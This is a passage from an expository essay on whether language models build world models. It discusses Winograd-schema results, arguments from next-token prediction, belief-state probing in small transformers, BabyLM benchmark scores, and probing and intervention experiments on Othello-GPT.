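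Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the test's designers, conclude that the test never required the knowledge it was supposed to require. They say it was a mistake to assume that because people use common sense to resolve pronouns, machines must too. One could instead conclude that the models had acquired that knowledge.

Some evidence supports them. *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested RoBERTa, a language model, after extra training on WinoGrande, a set of more than 40,000 similar problems written by paid online workers. The model answered 89.7% of the original sentences correctly, but it got both halves of a pair right only 79.4% of the time. The researchers then deleted the two candidates from the sentences, leaving fragments like "doesn't fit into because it is too large". A person could only guess the answer, but the model still chose correctly 60.7%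 of the time, so the sentences must contain hints that their designers missed.

These hints can't explain all of the model's success, because without the candidates it got both halves right for only 40.4% of pairs, against 25% for guessing. But when Elazar and colleagues tested RoBERTa and two similar models without the extra training, asking them to fill in "large" or "small" after "the trophy is too", the models did no better than chance on pairs. The researchers concluded that much of the apparent common sense came from training on pronoun problems rather than from predicting text.

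That conclusion did not hold for larger models. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, scored 87.5% on WinoGrande with only a few examples in its prompt, compared with 94% for people. Gevers and colleagues are sceptical, because every model they tested did worse when they reworded WinoGrande's sentences so that the missing name came at the end. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2 fell from 78% to 70%. Rewording should not matter to a system that knows about trophies and suitcases. But some of the drop may come from a change in scoring. For the original sentences, they compared the probabilities of the words after the name, and for the reworded ones, the probability of the name itself. One popular training corpus contains 58.2% of the original schemas, but Gevers and colleagues found that memorization had little effect on WinoGrande scores.

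A model that answers both halves correctly in four out of five pairs is using more than which words tend to occur together. It might represent the sizes of containers and their contents, or it might have learned that after "doesn't fit in", "too big" goes with the first noun and "too small" with the second. We can't tell which from its right and wrong answers alone.

### Predicting what produced the text

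More recent versions of the argument start from the fact that language models learn by predicting the next word. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the discoverers of the sentiment neuron, gave an example in the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022). On the last page of a mystery novel, the detective is about to name the culprit. A reader can tell from grammar that a name comes next, and from word counts that it is probably the name of one of the characters. To do better than that, the reader must have followed the clues. Sutskever concluded that a system that is really good at predicting the next word, including this one, must have understood something important about the novel. He admitted that "understanding" is a nebulous concept, but said that prediction has the advantage of being measurable.

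Sutskever responded to the objection that prediction is only statistics in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. "Like it is statistics but what is statistics?" he said. He argued that to compress the statistics of text, a network needs to capture whatever in the world produces them. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) also quotes him as saying that the network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text".

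The same reasoning can apply to dynamics models. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that text is full of descriptions of actions and their consequences. If a sentence breaks off after "She let go of the glass and it", the next word depends on what happens to a glass when someone lets go of it. If a passage describes a whole glass and then a broken one, the missing words may describe the action that broke it.

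The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. Suppose someone multiplies two prime numbers and writes down the product followed by the primes. The writer only has to multiply, but the predictor gets the product first and has to factor it, which is easy for 15 and practically impossible for very large numbers. Similarly, a scientist can report an experiment's result after observing it, but a predictor has to work out the result. A perfect predictor would also have to anticipate the mistakes people make. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task keeps rewarding ability beyond the level of the people who wrote the text.

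Several commenters on the post accepted that conclusion but objected to the title, because it describes what these systems are, while the argument is about the task they were trained on. One also noted that the lowest possible error on a task is weak evidence of the error a particular system will achieve. In Yudkowsky's own example, the task rewards factoring large numbers, but he says GPT obviously won't learn to do it.

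A model trained to predict the next token may contain more than word frequencies. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training with evolution, which shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, though people doing arithmetic are not thinking about reproduction. The essay describes Anthropic's research on how its model Claude predicts where lines end in fixed-width text. The network tracks its position in the current line and compares it with the expected line length. In this small case, the need to predict a token led the network to model quantities that the text doesn't state.

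### Which histories a perfect predictor must tell apart

A theory called computational mechanics, which began as a way to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, makes Sutskever's claim precise. During training, a model pays a penalty of $-\log_2 q(x)$, where $q(x)$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the true probabilities are $p(x)$, the average penalty is

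$$-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 q(x),$$

which is lowest when $q = p$. An optimal predictor therefore gives the true probabilities after every history that can occur.

A next-token predictor has to track some differences between histories that don't affect the next token, because they affect later ones. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use a simple process that shows this. The process produces a 0, a 1 and a random digit, over and over. Someone who starts reading in the middle and sees "01" knows that the next digit is the random one, so the chance of a 0 is one half. After "10" the chance of a 0 is also one half, because the reader can't tell where in the cycle they are. If a 0 comes next in both cases, the histories become "010", which must be followed by a 0, and "100", which must be followed by a 1. A predictor that had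 treated "01" and "10" as the same could not predict both correctly.

The general argument works the same way. Let $h$ and $h'$ be two histories that give different probabilities to some future $x_1x_2\dots x_n$. The probability of that future is a product,

$$P(x_1 \dots x_n \mid h) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid h\,x_1 \dots x_{i-1}).$$

If the products for $h$ and $h'$ differ, at least one factor must differ. At that point, the two histories require different predictions even though the same tokens have followed both. A system that reduced both histories to the same summary would make the same prediction for both, so it would be wrong for at least one.

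A history often matters because it is evidence about something hidden. If a process has hidden states, the probabilities of those states given the past contain all the information the past provides about the future. Shai and colleagues call this set of probabilities a belief state. An optimal predictor has to track the belief state, or at least every difference in it that would change predictions about the future. In tic-tac-toe, the moves fully determine the position, so the belief state is simply the board.

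### Umbrellas in a diary

A hypothetical diary has one word for each day, either "umbrella" or "hat". The weather comes in wet and dry spells, which are not recorded in the diary. Each day has the same weather as the day before with probability 0.9. On a wet day the diarist writes "umbrella" with probability 0.8, and on a dry day with probability 0.1.

Let $w$ be the probability, before we read a day's entry, that the day is wet. The chance of "umbrella" is $0.8w + 0.1(1-w)$. If we do read "umbrella", the probability that the day was wet becomes

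$$v = \frac{0.8w}{0.8w + 0.1(1-w)},$$

and the probability that the next day is wet is $w' = 0.9v + 0.1(1-v)$.

We start from even odds, $w = 0.5$. One "umbrella" raises the probability that the day was wet to 0.89. The wet spell may end overnight, so the probability that the next day is wet is 0.81, and the chance of another "umbrella" is $0.8 \times 0.81 + 0.1 \times 0.19$, or about 0.67. If a second "umbrella" follows, the same steps put the chance of a third at 0.71. Someone with only a table of how often each word follows another would predict 0.67 both times.

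| Diary so far | Chance that the next day is wet | Chance of "umbrella" next | Chance according to the last word alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| umbrella | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| umbrella, umbrella | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| hat, umbrella | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| hat, hat, umbrella | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

The number $w$ is a state model of the weather, with allowance for uncertainty. Updating it takes a small dynamics model as well, because the predictor has to know how often spells end. Shai and colleagues write the rule for any number of hidden states as

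$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

Here $\eta$ lists the probabilities of the hidden states, and the table $T^{(x)}$ gives the probability of producing the token $x$ while moving from one state to another. Multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$, a column of ones, adds up the entries, and dividing by this total makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

### A test on small transformers

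The proof about summaries applies directly to recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry forward only a fixed-size set of numbers. Today's language models are transformers, which can look back at all the earlier tokens in their input. A transformer could therefore treat two histories alike at first and use the earlier tokens to tell them apart later. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the theory's implications for transformers are much less obvious, so they ran experiments.

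Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict sequences of the letters A, B and C generated by a process with three hidden states. A belief state gives the probability of each hidden state, given the letters so far. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief state can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The process's belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers computed the correct belief state for every input and fitted a linear probe to predict it from the 64 activations in the network's last layer, and the probe's output reproduced the fractal.

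Shai and colleagues tested whether a probe with 64 inputs was flexible enough to draw almost any picture. When they paired the activations with the wrong belief states, the fractal collapsed to a point in the middle of the triangle. A probe fitted to only 20% of the data also worked about as well on the other 80%. The pattern emerged gradually during training and became more accurate as the network's predictions improved.

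In this process, belief states that are far apart also tend to give different predictions for the next letter, so the network might have been representing only those predictions. A second experiment tested this with a process that produces two random digits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give identical predictions for the next digit. A network that represented only these predictions would not need to distinguish those states. But the distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between the true belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is a perfect match) and poorly matched the distances between next-digit predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$).

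This time the probe had to use the activations of all the layers together, because no single layer contained the full belief state. The last layer had lost distinctions that didn't matter for predicting the next digit.

These results are good evidence that training on prediction can make a network represent more than it needs to predict the next token. They do not show that the network uses these representations, because Shai and colleagues made no interventions and did not test whether the network updates its beliefs by anything like the rule above. Shai and colleagues also mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the digit process perfectly but does not represent the belief states linearly. A network can therefore predict perfectly without storing beliefs in a form that a linear probe can read, although the trained networks did store them that way.

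The experiments were also tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. A language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens, and a complete belief state for ordinary text would have far more dimensions than the network has activations. The network could hold only a compressed version, and we can't yet predict from the theory what information that version would keep.

### How much tracking is worth

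The theory is about optimal predictors, and no language model is optimal. The less that tracking hidden states improves predictions, the closer a model can get to optimal without tracking them, and the improvement can be very small.

In the diary, a predictor that ignores the past averages a penalty of 0.99 bits per word. Using the table based on the last word lowers the penalty to 0.88, and tracking the weather perfectly lowers it to about 0.84, so the table achieves about three quarters of the possible improvement. A table based on the last three words needs only eight rows and achieves more than 95% of it. A network trained on this diary could therefore come very close to the best possible score without representing the weather.

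The mystery novel is a more extreme case. If there are four equally likely suspects, knowing the culprit saves a model two bits when it predicts the name the detective finally gives. Averaged over a novel of 100,000 words, that is 0.00002 bits per word, and the model gains much more by getting punctuation right. A model may still learn to follow clues because the same ability helps it predict a great deal of other text, but the last page of a mystery novel hardly affects its training.

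However, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table based on the last three would need $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ rows, and most of those combinations would never occur in the training data. A model with limited capacity can save space by keeping track of a few hidden facts instead of storing what follows every combination of words. This saving is probably a better reason than optimality to expect some world models in language models. The argument applies best to facts that affect many predictions, such as who is speaking or where a scene takes place.

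### Shortcuts to the right state

Even a network that always correctly identifies the current state may not have tracked the changes that led to it. For example, if a light switch starts in the off position, one can work out whether the light is on by updating its state after every flip, or by counting the flips and checking whether the total is odd. Both methods give the same answer, but counting never represents the switch's positions between the first and last flips.

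In 2022, Bingbin Liu and colleagues studied such methods in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*. An automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them. They proved that a transformer can work out an automaton's state after $T$ steps with a number of layers that grows only as the logarithm of $T$. It can combine steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so about ten rounds cover a thousand steps. For many automata, including the light switch, a fixed number of layers is enough. Liu and colleagues also found that transformers learn shortcuts through ordinary training, and that these shortcuts can fail on sequences unlike the training data.

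A network with a shortcut can still have a world model. If it represents the final state and uses it for its predictions, it has a state model. But good predictions on familiar sequences don't show that the network has learned the rule for a single step, which it would need for a dynamics model that works in new situations.

None of this puts an upper limit on what networks learn, since training can also teach them features they don't need for predicting the next token. There is also a theorem that sufficiently capable agents must contain world models, but it is about achieving goals, not predicting text.

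### Only what makes a difference to the text

Even an optimal predictor needs to represent only differences that can eventually show up in the text. In the diary, the hidden states could just as well be the moods of a diarist who writes "umbrella" more often when gloomy. With the same probabilities, the predictor would do exactly the same calculations. It has to represent that there are two lasting conditions and how they affect the words, but it cannot learn from the diary that one of them is rain. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden processes can produce the same sequences, and that we should expect a predictor to represent only the smallest of them.

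Ordinary text contains much more information than this diary, because people write about the same things in many different ways. In a conversation published as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (Thompson, 2023), Sutskever said that models can learn from text alone which colours are similar, as Piantadosi and Hill had also noted. He thinks such visual information leaks into text slowly, so a model needs many words to learn what a person learns by looking. He expects few things to be strictly impossible to learn from text, and describes the relation between text and images as an "exchange rate".

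The world affects text only through the people who write it. Someone who believes a false rumour will write as if it were true, and a good predictor of their next sentence has to account for that belief. Whether the rumour is true matters for the prediction only if the facts later change what someone writes. The mystery novel in Sutskever's example describes no real murder. The clues point to the culprit because the author arranged them to, and a predictor that names the right character has inferred something about the author's plan.

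## The case that grammar and knowledge of the world are separate abilities

The octopus that can keep up small talk but cannot help with a bear has one kind of competence and lacks another. Mahowald and colleagues think real systems can also have one without the other, because grammar and the wider use of language depend on different machinery. They warn against inferring from fluent sentences that a system is a capable thinker, or from a failure of reasoning, such as a wrong sum, that it has not really learned language.

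"Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models" argued in 2023 that language models had come close to people in grammar but remained inconsistent in everything else. The paper expected that closing the gap would take more than training models to predict text. Models might need further training in particular skills, or separate components for those skills, which engineers could build in or which might form during training. Models have since become far better at reasoning, but this doesn't count against the view, because developers gave them a lot of that further training.

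### Reasoning without grammar

Most of the argument rests on evidence about the brain. Reading, listening, speaking and signing activate a set of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left side. *Functional specificity for high-level linguistic processing in the human brain* (Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher, 2011) describes brain scans of volunteers as they read and as they did other tasks, including arithmetic, memory exercises and listening to music. The language areas responded strongly to sentences and little or not at all to most of the other tasks.

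Brain damage offers a more direct test, because it shows what people can still do when these areas no longer work. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) studied three men with severe aphasia, a loss of language, after large injuries to the left side of the brain. The men had trouble with sentences like "The man killed the lion", in which only word order shows who killed whom. Yet they could subtract, where order also matters, and work out expressions with brackets. In 2000, Varley and Michael Siegal had found that a man with a similar loss of grammar did well on tests of causal reasoning and of understanding other people's mistaken beliefs.

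Juliana Baldo and colleagues, however, found in 2005 that stroke patients with worse language also tended to do worse on a card-sorting puzzle that requires no speech. But a large stroke often damages neighbouring areas too, which could explain the link, and even a few people who reason well without grammar show that it is possible. Those people had all grown up with language, so their cases don't show whether a child could learn to reason without it.

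People with aphasia show that thought can survive the loss of grammar. To show the reverse, that a system can use language while knowing little about the world, we need people whose grammar is intact but whose knowledge or reasoning is impaired.

### Fluent speech with impaired knowledge

In *Laura* (1990), the linguist Jeni Yamada described a young woman with a non-verbal IQ in the low 40s who spoke in long sentences with embedded clauses. She had almost no grasp of number, and what she said was often wrong or out of place. In *The Mind of a Savant* (1995), Neil Smith and Ianthi-Maria Tsimpli described Christopher, who could not look after himself and did poorly on most non-verbal tests but could read, write or speak more than fifteen languages.

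Both cases are weaker evidence than they look. Laura did much worse on tests of grammar comprehension than her speech would suggest. Most children know the main rules of their language by the age of four or five, so a preschool child's general ability may be enough to learn them. Christopher's verbal IQ was close to normal, so his abilities were uneven rather than generally impaired. Smith and Tsimpli themselves found that his talent lay in words and their endings, while his syntax in other languages relied heavily on English. The psychologist Elizabeth Bates was among the critics who doubted that such cases reveal a language faculty independent of the rest of the mind.

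Williams syndrome is a genetic condition that often combines sociable, fluent speech with low general ability. Researchers used to cite it as a third example, but Annette Karmiloff-Smith and colleagues tested people with the syndrome in 1997 and found clear weaknesses in their grammar.

Semantic dementia provides better evidence. People with this disease gradually lose their knowledge of what things are, and may no longer recognize a zebra or know what a corkscrew is for. In 1992, John Hodges and colleagues described five patients whose grammar and pronunciation held up comparatively well. Such patients still speak fluently, but they increasingly replace specific nouns with words like "thing". They can often still reason and remember recent events, so they have lost knowledge of kinds of things but still have some model of their surroundings. They also learned their grammar before the disease,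 when their knowledge was intact.

### Passing the content on

If grammar and knowledge are separate in the brain, understanding a story must involve passing information between them. Casto, Ivanova, Fedorenko and Kanwisher (2025) propose in *What does it mean to understand language?* that the language system by itself provides only a shallow reading. To understand a text deeply, the brain has to export its content to other regions, which build a model of the situation, retrieve facts and memories, or represent sights and movements. In the case of Ali and the piano, the language system would work out what the sentences say, and some system for spatial reasoning would work out where the piano ends up.

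One reason to think the language system needs this help is that it seems to work on very short stretches of text. Tamar Regev, Casto and colleagues (2024) analysed recordings from electrodes in the brains of 22 patients and identified three groups of nerve cells, which seemed to combine about one, four and six words respectively. Six words can be enough to connect a verb with its subject, but not to keep track of a plot.

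The proposal suggests an answer to Sutskever's argument about the mystery novel. A reader who predicts the culprit's name uses much more than the language system, so a correct prediction would show functional competence, which grammar alone isn't expected to provide. But the proposal is about brains and is offered as a hypothesis to test. It leaves open whether training on text could also build the other systems in a network.

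### How to test grammar and knowledge separately

Small language models allow a more controlled comparison, because researchers can decide how much text they learn from. Since 2023, an annual competition called BabyLM has invited entrants to train models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the call for the latest round, describes these limits as "human-sized amounts of data". Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that a child hears 10 million words in the first two to five years, and somewhat fewer than 100 million by the age of twelve.

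The organizers test grammar mainly with BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". The model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026, *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*). The meaning of a sentence has a large effect on its probability, and comparing two nearly identical sentences helps to cancel out that effect.

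The competition tests knowledge of the world with EWoK, the source of the question about Ali and the piano, which grammar does not help answer. Guessing gives a score of 50% on both tests.

The table shows leading entries from two rounds. Mueller, Ross and colleagues (2024) report in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* that the model GPT-BERT won both text tracks that year. The 2026 scores come from *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* by Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026). Their larger model had the highest EWoK score of the 55 entries in its track when they wrote. Their smaller model ranked sixth of 127 on EWoK and eighth on BLiMP.

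| Round | Training text | Entry | BLiMP (%) | EWoK (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 million words | GPT-BERT | 81.2 | 54.6 |
| 2024 | 100 million words | GPT-BERT | 86.1 | 58.4 |
| 2026 | 10 million words | Brasoveanu and colleagues | 72.3 | 52.9 |
| 2026 | 100 million words | Brasoveanu and colleagues | 79.5 | 59.5 |

The lower BLiMP scores in 2026 don't mean that the field went backwards, because the test conditions had changed. Entrants in 2024 could train on their text as many times as they liked. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the organizers then capped the total number of words a model may see, including repetitions, at 100 million in the smaller track and a billion in the larger one. They also rewrote the evaluation software.

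Within each round, models did much better on grammar than on world knowledge. GPT-BERT scored 86.1% on BLiMP, which is within 2.5 points of the human score and more than nine tenths of the way from guessing to human performance. On EWoK, where people get about 95% right, it got less than a fifth of the way. Most of the other 2024 entries scored close to 50% on EWoK, and Mueller and colleagues concluded that current systems do not learn world knowledge from 100 million words.

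### What a score near chance can mean

That conclusion is a little too strong, since 58% or 59% on a test with thousands of questions is well above chance. It also depends on how the software handles ties. Many entrants in 2024 first reported EWoK scores of 60% to 70%, when the software was resolving ties in favour of the first option. After the organizers made it break ties at random, most of these scores fell to between 50% and 60%.

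The best of the much larger open models that Ivanova and colleagues tested scored about 80% on EWoK, so the test is within reach of models trained on text. Unknown words are not the whole problem either, because the organizers removed every question containing a word that was missing from the training text or occurred there only once. However, a model can learn little about a word from two occurrences, and Mueller and colleagues suspect that the texts, mostly conversations, subtitles and children's books, may not contain the knowledge that EWoK requires. They also suggest that current designs learn linguistic patterns more easily than relations between concepts.

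The models might also be too small. Yam and Paek (2024), in *What Should Baby Models Read?*, trained models with between 18 million and 705 million parameters on 10 million words. EWoK scores stayed between 49.6% and 51.2%, whatever the size of the model or the type of text. On BLiMP, the best score rose from 63.7% for the smallest model to 66.8% for the largest. With so little text, extra capacity alone did not improve knowledge of the world. But Yam and Paek trained for only four passes through the text and used the same settings throughout, which may have held the larger models back.

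Other tests give similar results. In one, a text describes someone putting things into numbered boxes and taking them out, and the model has to choose the correct contents from five candidates, so guessing gives 20%. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, compared ten leading entries in the 10-million-word track, which scored between 16.6% and 29.4% on the box test. On a test of everyday physical knowledge, where guessing gives 37.5%, the same entries scored between 36.1% and 40.7%. Box scores can vary widely between training runs. When Brasoveanu and colleagues trained one of their larger models three times from different random starting points, two versions scored about 21% and the third almost 34%. Still, a single scoring fault is unlikely to explain similar results on three tests with different formats.

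A French experiment adds less support for this pattern than it appears to. In *Right Tool, Right Job*, Wasserman and Beauchemin (2026) trained a model with 125 million parameters on 92 million words of French. The model chose correctly in 86% of minimal pairs from a grammar test written for Quebec French. On EWoK, it scored between 49.86% and 50.95% under four conditions, all within the range of 47.9% to 52.1% that guessing would normally produce on 2,200 questions. The conditions were the model as trained and three attempts to improve its score: adding Wikipedia articles chosen for EWoK's topics, putting lists of French and English word pairs before the question, and looking up relevant text. In a separate comparison, a version trained with the additional Wikipedia text scored 52.3%, just above the range.

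Wasserman and Beauchemin take this as a sign that a model can't acquire the necessary knowledge from so little training data. But they also expect a French model to score near chance on BabyLM's English tests. They describe translating the other tests into French but don't mention translating EWoK. If EWoK's questions were in English, the model may have failed because it couldn't process the language.

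The grammar scores also have problems. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tested 14 models on words such as "ever", which fits in "Nobody has ever left" but not in "Somebody has ever left". For every language and size of model, the best predictor of success was whether an item could be solved from counts of short word sequences, so models may earn part of a high score on minimal pairs without learning a general rule. Small models have learned a lot of grammar but still struggle with harder constructions. Bazin and colleagues report that a model with GPT-2's design, trained on 10 million words, got only 65% on a set of these and was barely above chance on forming questions.

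### Separate, or only learned at different speeds?

Even if all these scores were perfectly reliable, they would show only that models learn grammar from less text than they need for knowledge of the world. Studies of brain damage face the same problem. If patients fail at chess but can still play draughts, the two games may depend on different abilities, or chess may be harder. Researchers therefore look for a second group who can play chess but not draughts. Aphasia and semantic dementia together come close to such a pair. Nobody has found a text-trained model with the opposite pattern to BabyLM's results, one that is accurate about how pianos and boxes behave but has bad grammar.

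In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2021) found that models learned most of the grammatical features they tested from 10 to 100 million words, but needed billions for common sense and related skills. This difference in speed fits the second view as well as the third. If prediction drives both kinds of learning, a model would be expected to learn grammar first and facts about the world later, because a rule of agreement improves far more predictions than any single fact about boxes or bears.

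Mahowald and colleagues can accept this, because a model trained on only 100 million words still has grammar largely without knowledge of the world, whatever it would have learned from more text. But the results don't show that the two abilities remain separate in a model that has both.

### From a sentence to a page

Choosing the better of two short sentences is also much easier than writing a coherent page. Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li tested writing in *TinyStories* (2023). They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write a large collection of short stories in words that a three- or four-year-old would understand. Each request included a random noun, verb and adjective from a list of about 1,500 words, and often a feature such as dialogue or a sad ending, to vary the plots. Eldan and Li then trained very small models on the collection, gave them the beginnings of new stories to continue, and had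 GPT-4 grade the continuations.

Models with fewer than 10 million parameters could write consistent stories several paragraphs long in almost perfect grammar. By contrast, Eldan and Li noted that the smallest version of GPT-2, which has about 125 million parameters and was trained on web text, rarely stayed coherent for more than a few words.

As the models grew, their grammar scores levelled off first, at sizes where the stories still lacked coherence. When the researchers doubled the network's width (the number of activations per token) from 64 to 128, its continuations began to fit the beginning of the story. A model with one layer had great difficulty following instructions about the story's content, and a model with two layers did considerably better. The largest model, with about 80 million parameters, scored close to full marks for grammar and consistency but stayed well behind GPT-4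 in creativity.

These models did need some knowledge. If a story says that a girl asked for a dog and her mother refused, she might sensibly ask for a cat next, and the model has to keep track of both the refusal and the girl's fondness for animals. But the world of the stories is tiny, with children, parents, pets, toys and parks, and hardly any history, geography or technology.

The models' grammar was also good partly because of what they wrote about. When Yam and Paek trained models on 10 million words of *TinyStories*, their models scored between 51% and 59% on BLiMP and about 50% on EWoK. They used only a small part of the collection, so the comparison with Eldan and Li is not exact. Still, a model writing a story can avoid any construction or subject it can't handle, which it can't do on a test.

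Fluent writing can begin to require knowledge as early as the second sentence, though there is no fixed length at which this happens. Yang and colleagues give the example of a key that someone moves from a drawer to a box. A model that relies on the usual association between keys and drawers will continue in perfect English but put the key in the wrong place. Writing anything that reports changes and then depends on them, such as a story, a recipe or directions to a station, requires at least a state model of the few things mentioned.

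A system could produce pages of greetings, praise and general remarks without keeping track of anything, because such sentences hardly constrain one another. A children's story requires more, but it introduces most of what matters as it goes along, and the rest is common to thousands of other stories. The demands grow quickly once a text depends on facts it does not state. Advice on treating a fever or meeting a bear can be wrong from the first sentence, and a system that has to answer questions on any subject cannot avoid such topics as a storyteller can.

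## Do models trained on board games track the board?

To test whether a network represents the world a text describes, researchers need to know what that world is like, and ordinary prose often leaves this vague. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) used chess because a list of moves determines the position exactly. They trained transformers on lists that recorded each move as the square a piece leaves followed by the square it reaches. After a series of moves, they could give a model the first square of the next move and check whether it continued with a square that the piece there could reach. Correct answers suggest that a model tracks the position, but they don't show how. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) therefore looked inside a network trained on Othello, which has simpler rules than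 chess.

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs of their colour on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour.

With rows lettered from the top and columns numbered, Othello starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. If Black opens at C5, the white disc on D5 lies between C5 and E5, so it turns black. If White replies at C6, the same disc lies on a diagonal between C6 and E4, so it turns white again. The record of this game, "C5, C6", doesn't mention D5, although the disc there has changed colour twice. A player needs to know the colours of the discs to work out which moves are legal next, and the record doesn't include them.

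### Othello-GPT

Li and Hopkins's team trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network has eight layers, 512 activations per token in each layer and about 25 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. The researchers gave it no rules and no picture of a board, so it was never told that C4 is next to B4.

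After training, the move the network rated most probable was illegal in 0.01% of positions from new games, compared with 93.29% before training. A second version, trained on a much smaller set of championship games, had an error rate of 5.17%. To rule out memorization, the researchers trained a third version on games that never opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate on games missing from its training data was still only 0.02%.

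Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of squares on the trained network, not much better than the roughly 27% on a network with random parameters. A probe can recover part of the board even from a random network because the network preserves some of the move list. Probes with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% on the trained network and about 25% on the random one. The high error rate on the random network suggests that these probes were not simply computing the board themselves.

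The intervention was the more important test. The researchers picked a square and gradually adjusted the activations $x$ until the probe reported a different disc there:

$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}.$$

Here $p(x)$ is the board the probe outputs, $B'$ is the board they wanted it to output, $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch between them, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. In one example they describe, an edit to a single layer did not last because the next layer restored the true colour, so they repeated the edit in every later layer.

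If the edited board had nine legal moves, for example, the researchers compared them with the network's nine most probable moves. They counted each illegal move among the nine and each legal move missing from them as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 without the edit to 0.12 with it. In another 1,000 cases, the edited board was one that no legal game could produce, and errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Remembered games could not supply the right moves for an impossible board, so the network must have computed its moves from the discs it represented. This means it had a state model that affected its predictions. Barenholtz's claim that such networks contain no model of the world is therefore wrong for this network, at least if a model can be recomputed for each prediction.

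### Mine and theirs

The linear probes had failed because of how the squares were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network represents a disc as belonging either to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. When they relabelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe got 99.6% of them right, compared with 75% when the labels were colours.

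A little algebra explains the difference. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be 1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. Writing 1 for black and −1 for white, the disc's colour is the product $mt$. Suppose the activations contain $m$ and $t$ but not their product. A linear probe can then compute only

$$am + bt + k.$$

A disc is black when $m$ and $t$ are both 1 or both −1, and white when one is 1 and the other −1. For each color, the probe's outputs for the two cases add up to $2k$. The probe therefore can't give positive numbers for both black cases and negative numbers for both white ones. A probe with a hidden layer can combine $m$ and $t$ in ways that a weighted sum can't.

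The network's encoding suits the game because the flipping rule is the same for both players, so one set of parameters can serve both. The episode also shows that a failed probe proves little, because the researcher may have chosen categories that the network doesn't use.

Classifying squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" made interventions simpler. At each layer, Nanda and colleagues added to the activations a fixed list of numbers that the probe associates with one of these categories. Flipping a disc this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing one reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found similar representations in other Othello transformers. Edits at certain layers, roughly halfway through the network, influenced the predicted moves.

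Nanda's team also found a linear code for the discs that the latest move had flipped. Editing this code changed the predicted moves, so the network uses some information about changes as well as about the current position. A person would update the board after every move, but an eight-layer network can't carry out up to 60 updates one after another, so it has to work out the board's state by some more parallel method.

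The network seems to combine a model of the board with shortcuts. From about the thirtieth move on, the correct set of legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so simple cues may be enough to predict legal moves. Yet edits to the network's internal board still changed its predictions accordingly in this part of the game.

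### Larger networks and real chess games

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven models, from GPT-2 to seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on all the random games, every model had an error rate below 0.1% for the next move. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Previous training on ordinary text often made the models worse at Othello.

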